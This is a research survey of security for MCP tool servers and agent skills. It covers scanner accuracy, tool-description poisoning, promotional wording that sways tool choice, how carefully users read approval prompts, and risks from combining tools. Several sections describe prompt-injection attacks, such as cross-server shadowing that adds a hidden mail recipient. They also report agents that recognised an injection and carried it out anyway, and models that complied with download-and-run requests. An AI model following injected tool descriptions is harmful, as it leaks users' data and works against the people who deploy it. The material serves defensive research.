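*Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of scanners for tool servers. The researchers collected 64,611 unique servers and built a system of AI agents that installs servers, diagnoses why they fail to start and repairs the setup. This let them run and observe more than 37,000 servers. Existing scanners flagged 96.89% of servers as risky. Fewer than half of the alerts in a sample checked by hand were correct, and different scanners gave inconsistent results for the same servers.

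A warning that applies to nearly every server is little help in choosing between them. A registry can't simply block every flagged server either, because its catalogue would be almost empty. But the finding doesn't show that most servers are safe. More than a third of the alerts could be correct, which would still mean many real flaws, and a sample of alerts can't reveal problems that every scanner missed.

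TrendAI's *Hunt Them All*, the earlier search behind the study of 9,695 servers, shows where false alarms come from. TrendAI gave an AI agent the source code of more than 19,000 servers, and the agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. The rest of the process went as follows:

1. A second agent, using the same model, removed obvious errors and kept just over 15,000 reports.
2. TrendAI took a random sample of 2,287 of these and gave them to an agent using a different model, which kept 438.
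3. People reviewed the 438 and confirmed 93, or 21.2%.

More than half of the 438 reports failed because the agent ignored the context. In some, it warned that a flaw could let an attacker write to a database, although the tool already let its users write to that database. The agent also reported missing authentication in 17% of cases after TrendAI had told it not to.

The 93 confirmed flaws make up about 4% of the sample. TrendAI multiplied this share by 19,000 servers to estimate that about 770 contain an exploitable flaw, with a range of 600 to 1,650. But the sample consisted of reports, not servers. Applying the same share to the 15,000 reports would suggest a little over 600 flaws, and fewer affected servers if some have more than one. The result also leaves out any real flaws among the reports that the last agent rejected, which TrendAI did not check by hand.

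Scanners for skills disagree partly because they examine different things. On ClawHub, VirusTotal checks a skill's files against the findings of around 70 antivirus engines and checks the reputation of web addresses. A second scanner searches code and text for risky patterns, such as commands that delete files or read stored passwords. NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses the skill's written instructions and declared capabilities.

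| Scanner | Share of all skills it flagged | Share of the 206 malicious skills it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 7.75% | 72.8% |
| Pattern search | 6.57% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 48.71% | 6.8% |

At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the 67,453 skills, but all three flagged only 468. For 81.9% of the flagged skills, only one scanner raised an alert. SkillSpector found most of the suspicious skills but few of the malicious ones, while VirusTotal found 72.8% of the malicious skills but few of the suspicious ones. VirusTotal's figure is not an independent measure of its accuracy, because its results helped determine which skills were labeled malicious.

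These differences arise because antivirus engines mainly recognise harmful programs, but only about 10% of the skills in the dataset came with code files. The rest can still do damage through the instructions they give an agent. SkillSpector can assess those instructions, but it also raises alerts about skills with good reasons for broad access. It gave its maximum risk score to a skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer. ClawHub rated the same skill clean because the skill was open about what it did.

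Churchill had a similar experience at Workloft, a small company that ran SkillSpector on 53 skills it already used. The scanner flagged 15 as skills not to install, almost all of them official plugins from the agent's vendor. The test was small and left out the scanner's language model, which might have improved the results. Still, a company that had set the scanner to block skills automatically would have lost many of its standard tools.

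Missed detections are harder to measure than false alarms because nobody knows how many malicious tools exist. Researchers can get around this by building malicious tools and testing scanners on them. In *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), one scanner detected only 4 of 120 servers built this way, though scanners have changed since. People who review skills by hand may also miss harmful content. VirusTotal, which analysed 35,878 skills in 2026, discusses this problem in *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026).

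Running a skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it cannot cause damage, would show more. Koc and colleagues consider this the most accurate way to assess risk but expensive for a whole registry. None of ClawHub's three scanners fully observes what a skill does when an agent runs it. Chen and colleagues' automated setup suggests sandbox testing could become cheaper for tool servers. A sandbox test still covers only the situations the tester thought to create.

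### Verified badges and popular tools

Users who cannot inspect a tool themselves often rely on a badge or a high star count. TrendAI found no significant difference in the average number of issues between verified and unverified servers. The average also differed little between popular and obscure servers, or between those with many and few code changes.

This is good evidence against treating a badge as proof of security, but weaker evidence that inspection does not work. TrendAI grouped together badges awarded for different reasons. Some directories inspect code, while others confirm who owns a server or count its stars and visitors. A badge that confirms ownership is unlikely to predict the number of programming errors. False alarms may also have hidden a real difference between verified and unverified servers. TrendAI had reviewed only a few hundred of its automated reports by hand,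 and if false alarms were spread evenly across all servers, they would make the two groups look more alike.

Servers from well-known publishers can have serious flaws too. TrendAI found 77 issues in seven servers from a commercial company whose products connect agents to corporate finance and personnel systems. It also found 101 issues in 13 of the more than 40 cryptocurrency trading servers published by an individual developer. The company's name offers some accountability, but a deployer would need to inspect both sets of servers before connecting them to anything valuable.

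Popularity is still useful for deciding what to inspect first. A flaw in a server with 80,000 stars could affect far more people than the same flaw in a server that almost nobody uses. A registry that uses stars as an admission threshold, as Stacklok's does, should treat them as a measure of reach and look elsewhere for evidence of security.

### How many reviewers a registry needs

Even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if malicious tools are rare. Suppose a registry has 10,000 tools, 40 of them malicious, and its scanner catches 90% of the malicious tools and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The scanner would flag 36 malicious tools and 996 harmless ones.

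| | Malicious | Not malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 36 | 996 | 1,032 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 8,964 | 8,968 |
| Total | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |

Only 36 of the 1,032 alerts, or about 3.5%, are correct. The assumed rate of 40 malicious tools in 10,000 is close to the one in 300 that ESET reported for skills, so the example is realistic. If a reviewer needs half an hour for each alert, which is also an assumption, the queue takes 516 hours, or about 13 working weeks. That is more than 14 hours of review for each malicious tool found.

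A better catch rate would barely shorten the queue. If the scanner caught all 40 malicious tools, 3.9% of alerts would be right. If it instead wrongly flagged 1% of harmless tools, there would be about 136 alerts and roughly one in four would be right. A registry that wants to save reviewers' time should therefore reduce false alarms first, which it can do by testing each rule on software known to be clean. VirusTotal's *Process trees in Livehunt* (2026) describes a rule, written to detect ordinary malware, that matched 19 of 43 clean files. Its developers then dropped the part that caused those matches.

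Another option is to send a tool to a reviewer only if two scanners flag it. In the example, adding a second scanner with the same accuracy and unrelated errors would reduce the queue to about 132 alerts, but the registry would miss about eight malicious tools instead of four. Real scanners may do much worse under this rule because they look for different things. On ClawHub, requiring both VirusTotal and SkillSpector to flag a skill would have caught at most 14 of the 206 malicious ones. A registry should treat such scanners as separate sources of evidence and decide what each kind of alert should trigger.

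The size of the catalogue matters as much as the scanner. At the same illustrative rates, the 950 or so tool servers in Claude's directory would produce about 98 alerts, which one person could review in little more than a week. Spending half an hour on every server would take that person about 12 weeks. The MCP Registry, with more than 21,000 servers, would produce over 2,200 alerts, which would take around 1,100 hours to review. ClawHub's 25,710 suspicious and malicious ratings would take one person more than six years to review. These estimates cover a single pass, and new submissions and updates would add to them.

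An open registry is therefore unlikely to have people review every alert carefully unless it has a large staff. It can automatically withhold tools that match known malware while a person checks the match, and show less serious alerts to users as warnings without blocking the tool. Reviewers can start with tools that handle private data, send information out or run commands, especially if many people use them. They should also group alerts by publisher, since one decision about a publisher might settle hundreds of cases.

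The registry also needs to know which malicious tools its scanner misses. Running the scanner on malicious tools that the registry has already removed is a quicker way to find out than checking unflagged tools at random, though it only covers attacks that somebody has recognised before. In the example, only 4 of the 8,968 unflagged tools are malicious, so a reviewer who inspected 500 at random would have about a one in five chance of finding any.

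## Choosing among listed tools

Several inspected tools from verified publishers may do the same job. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, found 169 tools named send_email across five MCP registries. The household assistant needs only one of them to mail its summary to the accountant. It chooses largely based on text the competing publishers wrote, and that choice determines whose code handles the family's papers.

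### From a long list to one tool

If the host has only a few tools, the model chooses from the full list. If there are many, a search stage first narrows the list. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) and *Jenius Agent* (2026) describe similar designs:

1. The host or registry converts each tool's description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When a request arrives, the system converts it in the same way and compares it with each description. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, s(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖), which is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings.
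3. The system ranks the tools by this score and passes the best few to the model.
4. The model chooses one of them.

The publisher's text affects both the search and the model's choice. It documents what the tool does, and it also advertises the tool, since the publisher gains traffic when a model picks it. The text can also act as an instruction to the model.

These roles are hard to separate in practice. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two real servers, Context7 and one from Exa, that both look up programming documentation. The description of Exa's tool praised its results and urged models to use it for any coding task. As a result, a model could pick Exa's tool even when the user had asked for Context7. Advice on when to use a tool is a normal part of documentation, so a registry could not simply ban it.

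### How wording and order change the choice

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested whether praise alone changes which tool a model picks. Wang gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, a request and listings for two equally suitable tools. One listing also contained four kinds of praise, such as superlatives and claims of popularity, but no additional facts. Wang ran every trial with the listings in both orders. Nano picked the praised tool 96% of the time, up from 53% without the praise, and mini picked it 90% of the time, up from 47%. In applications that Wang had held back for a final test, the gains were smaller, at 35 percentage points for nano and 31 for mini. A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, helped less than praise with nano and about as much with mini.

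Praise also led the models to choose tools that could not do the job. Some tools had a numeric limit that was too low, such as a search tool that returned 5 results when the task needed 15. Praise raised nano's picks of these tools from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%. Neither model ever picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language.

Li and colleagues changed other parts of the listing, one at a time. They gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a choice of two, three or five tools that could all do the job. They then estimated the effect of each change with this model:

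Pr(tool i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if tool i has one version of the field and 0 if it has the other, β measures how strongly that difference affects the model's choice, and γᵢ measures the effect of the tool's position in the list. The parameter schema had the largest effect. Its median β was 3.82 among the statistically clear results with three tools, compared with 1.48 for the server's name. If order had no effect, a β of 3.82 would raise one tool's chance of selection from 33% to about 96%, and a β of 1.48 would raise it to about 69%.

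A small change to the schema could have a large effect. When the researchers renamed an email tool's "to" field "recipient_id", the models picked it in only 1–10% of two-tool trials. The new name may have suggested an ID number instead of an email address. The models also used the schema sensibly. When a request asked for a copy to a second person, all five chose the tool with a CC field, even when it was listed second.

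When the listings gave the models little basis for choosing between tools, the order of the tools often determined the choice. With identical listings, the two models Wang tested picked the first tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second. But the direction of this bias can vary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second tool in an exploratory experiment by Wang but the first in many of Li and colleagues' trials. A host therefore can't correct the bias by reversing the list. It could shuffle the tools for each request, which would spread the calls more fairly but would not help the model find the best tool.

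*BiasBusters* (2025) found that every model it tested either fixated on one provider or favoured tools near the top of the list. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) optimised a malicious tool's description so that the search would retrieve the tool and the model would choose it. The attack succeeded 96% of the time against GPT-4o on one benchmark, and two defences that train models to ignore injected instructions failed to stop it. Newer models seem somewhat harder to mislead with wording. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared two generations of models on five kinds of misleading description, and the newer models were less affected by three and equally affected by two.

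### Defences against promotional descriptions

Wang also tested several defences. A "Sponsored" label reduced picks of the promoted tool by 26 to 34 points in four of five models, but the tool still had an advantage in most models. A warning in the host's standing instructions that some tools were commercial partners had a clear effect only on Claude Sonnet 4.6, of 12 points.

The most useful change was to put each tool's capabilities and limits in separate fields and leave out the sales text. In the cases with numeric limits, this raised nano's correct picks from 49% to 88%, and mini's by 11 points. A publisher can enter a false limit as easily as a false claim, which Wang did not test, so somebody would still have to verify the fields.

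Publishers have little reason to give up praise on their own. If only one of two competitors uses it, that publisher gets nearly all the calls from a model like nano. If both use it, they again split the calls roughly equally, but whichever stops first loses calls. The registry or the host is better placed to remove the praise, because it can do so for every publisher at once.

### When one server's description affects another server's tool

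Suppose the household's receipt reader comes from a malicious publisher and its mail tool from a trustworthy one. The receipt reader's description, which the model reads along with the mail tool's, contains an instruction to add a hidden recipient to outgoing mail. When the user asks the assistant to mail the summary to the accountant, the model correctly picks the mail tool but adds the hidden recipient, and the mail tool sends the message as the model specified.

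*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, calls this cross-server tool shadowing. The malicious server never calls the trusted tool. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the server doesn't need access to files or email either, because it can get the model to use other tools that have this access.

Reviewing the mail tool cannot reveal the problem, because the cause is in text from another publisher. The mail tool's code works, its description is accurate, its signature is valid, and its logs would show a normal request. Someone who read the receipt reader's description might notice the instruction, but a sandbox test of the receipt reader alone would probably miss the instruction's effect, because there would be no mail tool to misuse. The host is often the first party to have both tools' descriptions.

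Li and Gao found a related problem. If two servers have tools with the same name, a host might call the tool from the wrong server.

*MCPTox* (2025) was an early test of a malicious tool placed beside the tools of a real, trusted server. It recorded which calls the models wrote. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) also ran the calls. They tested 18 models with 11 frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and with OpenAI's plain API. Each agent could use a malicious server and a trusted server with five working tools. They gave each agent an ordinary task in each of 45 attack scenarios, most of which attacked through the tool's description.

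The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid trials, ranging from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. In most successful attacks, the agent made a call that the attacker wanted, but the researchers confirmed that secret data had reached their server in only 12% of them. In 4 of the 10 successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model's answer identified the prompt injection, but the model then carried it out anyway.

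None of the frameworks checked descriptions for malicious instructions. Attacks on Pydantic AI had a success rate of only 16.6%, mainly because it refuses tools with duplicate names, which blocked 14 of the scenarios. Any host could easily adopt this rule. Shaikh and Montaruli also built a simple scanner for descriptions. It stopped 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, 6 of them because they legitimately mentioned another tool from the same server.

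The researchers sent five reports about these and similar weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's development kit said that hosts should review tool calls. LangChain, which makes a popular framework, replied that its library should pass on information unchanged. Microsoft and deepset, the company behind the Haystack framework, said that users should connect only servers they trust. In practice, this leaves safety checks to the host maker and the deployer.

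### Four policies for a host

A host can limit the agent's choice in four main ways, and can combine them.

| Policy | Cost in usefulness | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of tools | The agent cannot do a job that needs a tool nobody installed | One server's description can affect another server's tool |
| Approved list with free choice inside it | New tools have to wait for a review | Wording and order can still steer the choice, and descriptions can still interfere |
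| Open discovery with user confirmation | The user has to stop and judge unfamiliar tools | People approve harmful requests |
| Descriptions rewritten by the host | Each tool takes time and money to process, and the host needs its source code | The tool's output can still contain an injection |

If a fixed list has only one tool for each job, praise for a tool can't sway the agent's choice between competitors. Such a list suits repetitive work, such as processing the same kinds of invoice every month. It may also improve the agent's accuracy, since models choose less well from long lists.

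An approved list is more flexible, and it limits the damage from a poor choice because somebody has reviewed every publisher on it. The deployer can also name a default tool for common jobs and let the model choose only when the default won't do. The list should name individual tools, not just servers, because a typical host otherwise admits everything a server offers, as *Attested Tool-Server Admission* notes.

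### How carefully people read approval prompts

Open discovery gives the agent the widest choice but relies on users to catch mistakes, and the evidence on how well they do this is discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts in its coding agent. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the figure alone does not show carelessness.

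Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. However, Anthropic was arguing for that check, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects.

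Independent studies also report weak user review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information about what the action would do. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts.

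In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the task. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the task.

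Another group first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 but did not reliably save time overall. Yan added some people to this group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less certain.

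Better prompts can help people reject unsafe requests, but they take longer to read. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge safe and unsafe requests from an agent. With an ordinary prompt, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests and took a median of 16 seconds. Adding the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps reduced approvals to 32.5% but increased the time to 39 seconds. When the prompt organised the same facts around the action's consequences, approvals were 24.2% and the time was 33 seconds, although the study was too small to show that this version was better than the log. People also approved slightly fewer safe requests when they had more information.

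These studies tested approval of actions rather than of newly discovered tools, but they suggest that a host should rarely ask for approval and should explain each request more fully. It could ask once when the agent tries to use a tool from a new publisher, and show the publisher's verified name, the data the tool would receive and any approved tool that could do the same job.

### Rewriting descriptions from the code

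A host can also replace the publisher's description with its own. Ye and colleagues built a system that finds the code behind each tool, removes comments and other text that might mislead, and has a language model describe what is left. The system then runs the tool on test tasks and deletes any claims in the description that turn out to be wrong.

On 208 tasks with 52 real tools, the new descriptions raised an agent's success rate from 84.1% to an average of 87.7%. Half of the tasks came from the new descriptions, which may have biased the result in their favour. Producing a description with the cheapest commercial model tested cost about 1.3 cents and took 26 seconds. The system also removed the harmful or misleading wording from all seven published attacks the researchers tried.

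Attackers could still try to influence the new description through the code. The researchers had a model give functions and variables more flattering names over 15 rounds. Agents picked the altered tool between 45% and 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and the attack did not become more effective over successive rounds. The system was worse at conveying poor security. When agents chose between a tool and a copy that lacked security checks, they still picked the unsafe copy 41.6% of the time.

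The biggest limitation is that the host needs the tool's source code, so Ye and colleagues left remote servers out of their test. A host could still remove sales language and instructions about other tools from a remote server's tool descriptions, but it would have to trust the rest.

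## Checking whether tools that are safe alone are safe together

After the host chooses its tools, someone has to check them as a set, because tools that pass inspection separately can still be dangerous together. Computer security researchers have studied this kind of problem since the 1980s, at first in systems that handle both secret and public information.

### Guarantees that fail when systems connect

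Non-interference is a guarantee that nothing done by users with access to secrets affects what users without that access can see. Generalized non-interference extends this guarantee against information leaks to systems whose behaviour is partly unpredictable. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that connecting two systems that each have the generalized guarantee can produce a system that lacks it.

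Two small message-handling programs, A and B, illustrate the failure. Each receives secret messages from its users and sends out secret dummy messages at random. Each publicly reports whether the total number of secret messages it has received and sent is odd or even. When A runs alone, its report reveals nothing about what its users did, because the random dummies could have made the total odd or even regardless.

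Now suppose an engineer connects the programs so that each sends all its dummies to the other. Both programs count the same dummies, so their totals are equal when users send no messages. If A reports "odd" and B reports "even" at the same moment, anyone watching can tell that a user sent a secret message.

The leak depends on messages travelling in both directions. If A sent its dummies to B while B sent its own somewhere else, B's total would be unpredictable again. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) proves McCullough's conjecture that non-interference survives when there is no feedback, meaning no system's output can return to it through another system. It also shows how to connect systems with feedback and keep the guarantee.

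Feedback is common in agents because a tool's output can shape the next call to the same tool. The result for one-way connections is therefore unlikely to help a host much.

*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) explains why leaks are harder to reason about than most faults. A tester can check a rule such as "never delete a file" by looking at one run at a time. Non-interference also depends on which other runs were possible, because whatever the public saw must be consistent with different secret activity. Connecting two systems can rule out some of the runs that kept the secret activity uncertain. In the example, it ruled out the runs in which the two totals differed by chance.

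### Working out what a set of tools can reach

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, uses a simpler model, which considers what an agent is able to do and leaves aside what an observer could infer. It consists of a list of capabilities and a list of rules of the form "these together yield that". The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl(A), is everything the agent can reach from the set A by applying the rules. A host can compute it in rounds:

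C₀ = A

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ plus the result of every rule whose conditions are all in Cᵢ

The computation stops when a round adds nothing new. Someone also has to decide which capabilities are forbidden. A set is safe if its closure contains none of them.

Spera's main theorem is that two safe sets of capabilities can have an unsafe union. The proof needs only three capabilities and one rule. In the household example, let r be reading files, s sending data out, and l leaking documents. The rule is {r, s} → l, and l is forbidden, so {r} and {s} are each safe but their union is not.

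- cl({r}) = {r}, so reading files is safe by itself.
- cl({s}) = {s}, so sending data out is safe by itself.
- cl({r, s}) = {r, s, l}, so the two together are unsafe.

The same computation works when the danger is several steps away. Suppose the receipt reader can open images and the mail tool can send mail, and the host has three rules:

1. Opening images yields reading private documents.
2. Sending mail yields sending data out.
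3. Reading private documents and sending data out together yield leaking documents.

| Tools | Start | Round 1 adds | Round 2 adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt reader | Open images | Read private documents | Nothing | Safe |
| Mail tool | Send mail | Send data out | Nothing | Safe |
| Both | Open images, send mail | Read private documents, send data out | Leak documents | Unsafe |

"Unsafe" means the agent could leak documents, though it may never do so. The household needs both tools because the user wants the summary mailed to the accountant, so a host that refused every unsafe set of tools would refuse the job. The host would need a narrower rule, such as one about mail to unapproved addresses, and a way to enforce it while the agent runs.

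Spera concedes that the mathematics is old. The rules are equivalent to Horn clauses, a form of "if all of these, then that" logic that computer scientists had analysed by the 1970s. Security researchers have also studied for decades how attackers combine harmless privileges into a dangerous one. A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), restates the theorem as a one-rule program in Datalog, a database query language. Spera's contribution is to apply these ideas to agents, where a developer who validates each component separately has no guarantee that the combination is safe.

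Rules with several conditions seem to be common in practice. Spera examined 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more earlier capabilities together. An automated rule identified these steps in the larger benchmark, so the share is approximate. The share includes ordinary dependencies, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight, and does not measure how often a combination is dangerous.

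### Guarantees that survive

Some conclusions carry over from one set of tools to another. In Spera's model, removing tools from a safe set always leaves a safe set. If every rule has only one condition, the union of two safe sets is also safe, because one of the two sets could already reach each capability that the union can reach.

In this model, adding a tool can never make an unsafe set safe. This is a limitation, because some tools exist to reduce risk. A filter that removes account numbers from outgoing mail would make the household assistant safer, but the closure would still contain "leak documents". To represent the filter's effect, the person writing the rules would have to treat filtered and unfiltered mail as different capabilities.

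For information leaks, several guarantees survive any connection between two systems that both have them. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, proposed one called restrictiveness for this purpose. McLean compared others:

| Guarantee | What it requires | Survives a one-way connection | Survives feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Any secret activity is compatible with any public activity | Yes | Yes |
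| Noninference | The public could have seen the same things with no secret activity at all | Yes | Yes |
| Generalized non-interference | The public could have seen the same things with different secret inputs | Yes | Not always |

The guarantees that still hold when tools are combined can be too strict for useful work. If the accountant counts as public, separability would prevent the assistant from sending anything that depends on the family's papers, including the summary. Separability also applies only where public activity cannot affect secret activity, which rules out an assistant that reads incoming mail before it opens private files.

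Mantel (2002) writes in *On the Composition of Secure Systems* that more general theories exist for ordinary requirements. These theories cover requirements that something bad never happens or that something good eventually does, which include most of what a program is supposed to do. Each component can come with stated assumptions about its surroundings, and contracts for components build on this approach. Many security guarantees fall outside these theories because they concern the whole set of a system's possible runs.

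Mantel also showed that a combination can have a guarantee that nobody proved for its parts. If the components that handle secrets have no connection to the public ones, the system has most of the usual guarantees against leaks. A deployer could therefore give private files to one agent and outgoing mail to another, with no channel between them. This would work for unrelated jobs, but the household would have to copy the summary from one agent to the other by hand.

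### Risky pairs of skills on ClawHub

A theorem shows that safe tools can be unsafe together. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on ClawHub. They tried to download 5,128 skills and obtained 1,520. They then used a scanner to search each skill's code and instructions for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, using stored credentials and sending data over the network.

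The researchers defined ten forbidden patterns, each a combination of two or three capabilities. For example, the pattern for data theft combines reading files with sending data out. A skill was "safe alone" if it matched no pattern, though it could still contain flaws or malicious code. The researchers then checked whether each pair of safe skills matched a pattern when combined.

| Stage | Result |
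|---|---|
| Skills collected | 1,520 |
| Skills that matched a pattern alone | 869 |
| Skills that were safe alone | 651 |
| Pairs of safe skills | 211,575 |
| Pairs that matched at least one pattern | 47,075 (22.25%) |
| Matches, counting each pair and pattern separately | 78,878 |
| Matches that were real risks, estimated from an audit | About 14,400 (18.2%) |

The scanner was designed to miss as little as possible, so it raised many false alarms. For example, it could take "no API keys needed" in a skill's documentation as a sign that the skill used credentials. When a language model relabelled 50 of the skills, its agreement with the scanner was only slightly better than chance overall, and barely better than chance on whether a skill read files. This is a serious weakness because 71.6% of the flagged pairs matched the data theft pattern, which depends on reading files.

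To estimate how many matches were valid, the researchers sampled 200, 20 for each pattern. Two language models judged each match, and a person then reviewed their answers. A match counted as valid if both skills really had the capabilities and the harm was plausible in some workflow. The person accepted 39. After weighting each pattern by how often it occurred, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of all matches were valid, with a 95% interval from 11.3% to 27.4%.

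A few judgements had a large effect on this estimate. The only reviewer judged just 2 of the 20 data theft matches valid, but the data theft pattern made up 42.7% of all matches, so accepting one more would have raised the estimate by about two percentage points. The reviewer could see the models' answers before deciding and never overruled the models when they agreed with each other. An independent reviewer might have been harder to influence.

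The figure of 14,400 also counts some pairs more than once, because the patterns overlap. A pair that can read files, use credentials and send data out matches three patterns. If the matches for each pair are either all valid or all invalid, about 8,600 pairs are risky, or 4.05% of the total. Wang and colleagues did not test that assumption. Without it, their estimate implies only that at most 6.78% of pairs are risky.

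An agent with 20 skills chosen at random from the 651 has 190 pairs, of which the scanner would flag about 42 on average. Even at the lower rate of 4%, about eight pairs would be real risks.

More than half of the 1,520 ClawHub skills matched a forbidden pattern without being combined with another skill, usually because they had broad capabilities. If someone picked two skills at random, there would be about an 82% chance that at least one matched a pattern alone. Many users would therefore get the dangerous capabilities in a single skill, where an ordinary inspection could find them.

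### Does the combination cause the harm?

Wang and colleagues next tested whether models would act on a risky combination. They focused on the "dropper" pattern, in which an agent downloads a program and runs it. They put the text of two real skills in the model's instructions, turned off Claude Code's permission checks and asked directly for the download. They recorded the commands the models wrote, whether or not a download succeeded.

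Claude Haiku 4.5 complied in all 39 trials, which used 13 pairs of skills. In 36 it wrote commands to download and run the program, and in the other three it wrote only the download step. The researchers repeated the test with three of these pairs and stricter isolation from other settings. Haiku wrote the full sequence in all nine trials. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote only the download step in eight and refused once, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time.

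These trials could not show whether the skills made any difference, so as a control, the researchers gave six models from other companies the same request and changed only the skills in the instructions. These models had no tools to run, so the researchers judged their written replies.

| Skills in the instructions | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| One skill from the risky pair | 12 of 18 |
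| The other skill from the risky pair | 11 of 18 |
| Two unrelated skills | 12 of 18 |
| The risky pair | 11 of 18 |

The models complied most often with no skills installed, and no more often with the risky pair than with two unrelated skills. They were responding to an explicit request, so the trials are not evidence that combining the skills caused the behaviour. Wang and colleagues also conclude that the installed skills determine what an agent could do, while the request and the model largely determine what it does.

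The control does not show that combinations are harmless, though. Every model in the Claude trials had a command line, so it could download and run a program without either skill. In the control, none of the models could act. Neither design tested models that needed the skills to do something they otherwise couldn't, as the household assistant needs the mail tool to send anything.

A better test would give each tool one of the capabilities needed for the harm, then repeat the trials with one tool removed. It would also use an ordinary task with a hidden instruction, since the household would never ask for its own papers to be leaked. Wang and colleagues tried hidden instructions in some smaller experiments, but none of the instructions worked. Shaikh and Montaruli's attacks, which placed a malicious server beside a trusted one, succeeded more often, but their success rate varied greatly from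 model to model.

The six other models followed the download request in anywhere from one of nine trials to all nine. A deployer who tests a risky set of tools with a cautious model and finds no problem could get a very different result after switching models.

### The claim that ten servers carry a 92% risk

The most widely quoted figure on combined risk comes from Pynt, a company that sells API security. Yosef's *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs* reported that 9% of setups with one tool server were high-risk, rising to 52% with three servers and 92% with ten.

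Yosef looked for two traits in each server. According to *MCP Poses Security Risks*, 72% exposed a sensitive capability, such as running code or opening files, 13% accepted input from sources that nobody could fully check, such as email or web pages, and 9% had both traits. Yosef did not say how the figures for several servers were derived from these numbers.

The simplest method would assume that each server has an independent 9% chance of being high-risk. The chance that at least one of n servers is high-risk would then be 1 − 0.91ⁿ, or 61% for ten servers. This calculation counts only servers that are risky alone, so it leaves out the danger Yosef wrote about.

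A fairer calculation also counts a set if one server accepts unsafe input and a different one has a sensitive capability. Of the servers, 87% do not accept unsafe input, 28% have no sensitive capability and 24% have neither trait. If users picked servers at random, the chance that a set contains both traits would be:

1 − 0.87ⁿ − 0.28ⁿ + 0.24ⁿ

| Servers | Published figure | Independent 9% risks | Both traits anywhere in the set |
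|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 17% | 22% |
| 3 | 52% | 25% | 33% |
| 5 | 71% | 38% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 61% | 75% |

The published figures are higher than either calculation. For two or more servers, they are close to what independent risks of 20–22% per server would produce, but the figure for a single server is 9%. Yosef may have used other data, such as which servers people tend to install together, but nobody can check this without the method.

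The figure's meaning also changed as it spread. Yosef's page describes setups as "high-risk", while a press release from Pynt (2025) called the 9% an "exploitation risk". VentureBeat's headline, *MCP stacks have a 92% exploit probability*, went further. Having both traits makes an attack possible, but its probability also depends on whether anyone attempts it, how the model responds and what the host blocks.

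The general claim that risk grows with the number of servers is better supported. Yosef demonstrated attacks on real setups. In one, a web scraper fetched a page written by the attacker, a text-formatting tool passed its contents on as commands, and a third tool ran them. A deployer can reasonably conclude that they should remove unused servers, but should not use the 92% figure in a risk assessment.

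### Checking a set of twenty tools

Testing every combination of tools soon becomes impractical as the number of tools grows. There are n! / (k!(n − k)!) ways to choose k tools from n, so 20 tools form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million sets of two or more. A reviewer who spent half an hour on each pair and triple would need 665 hours.

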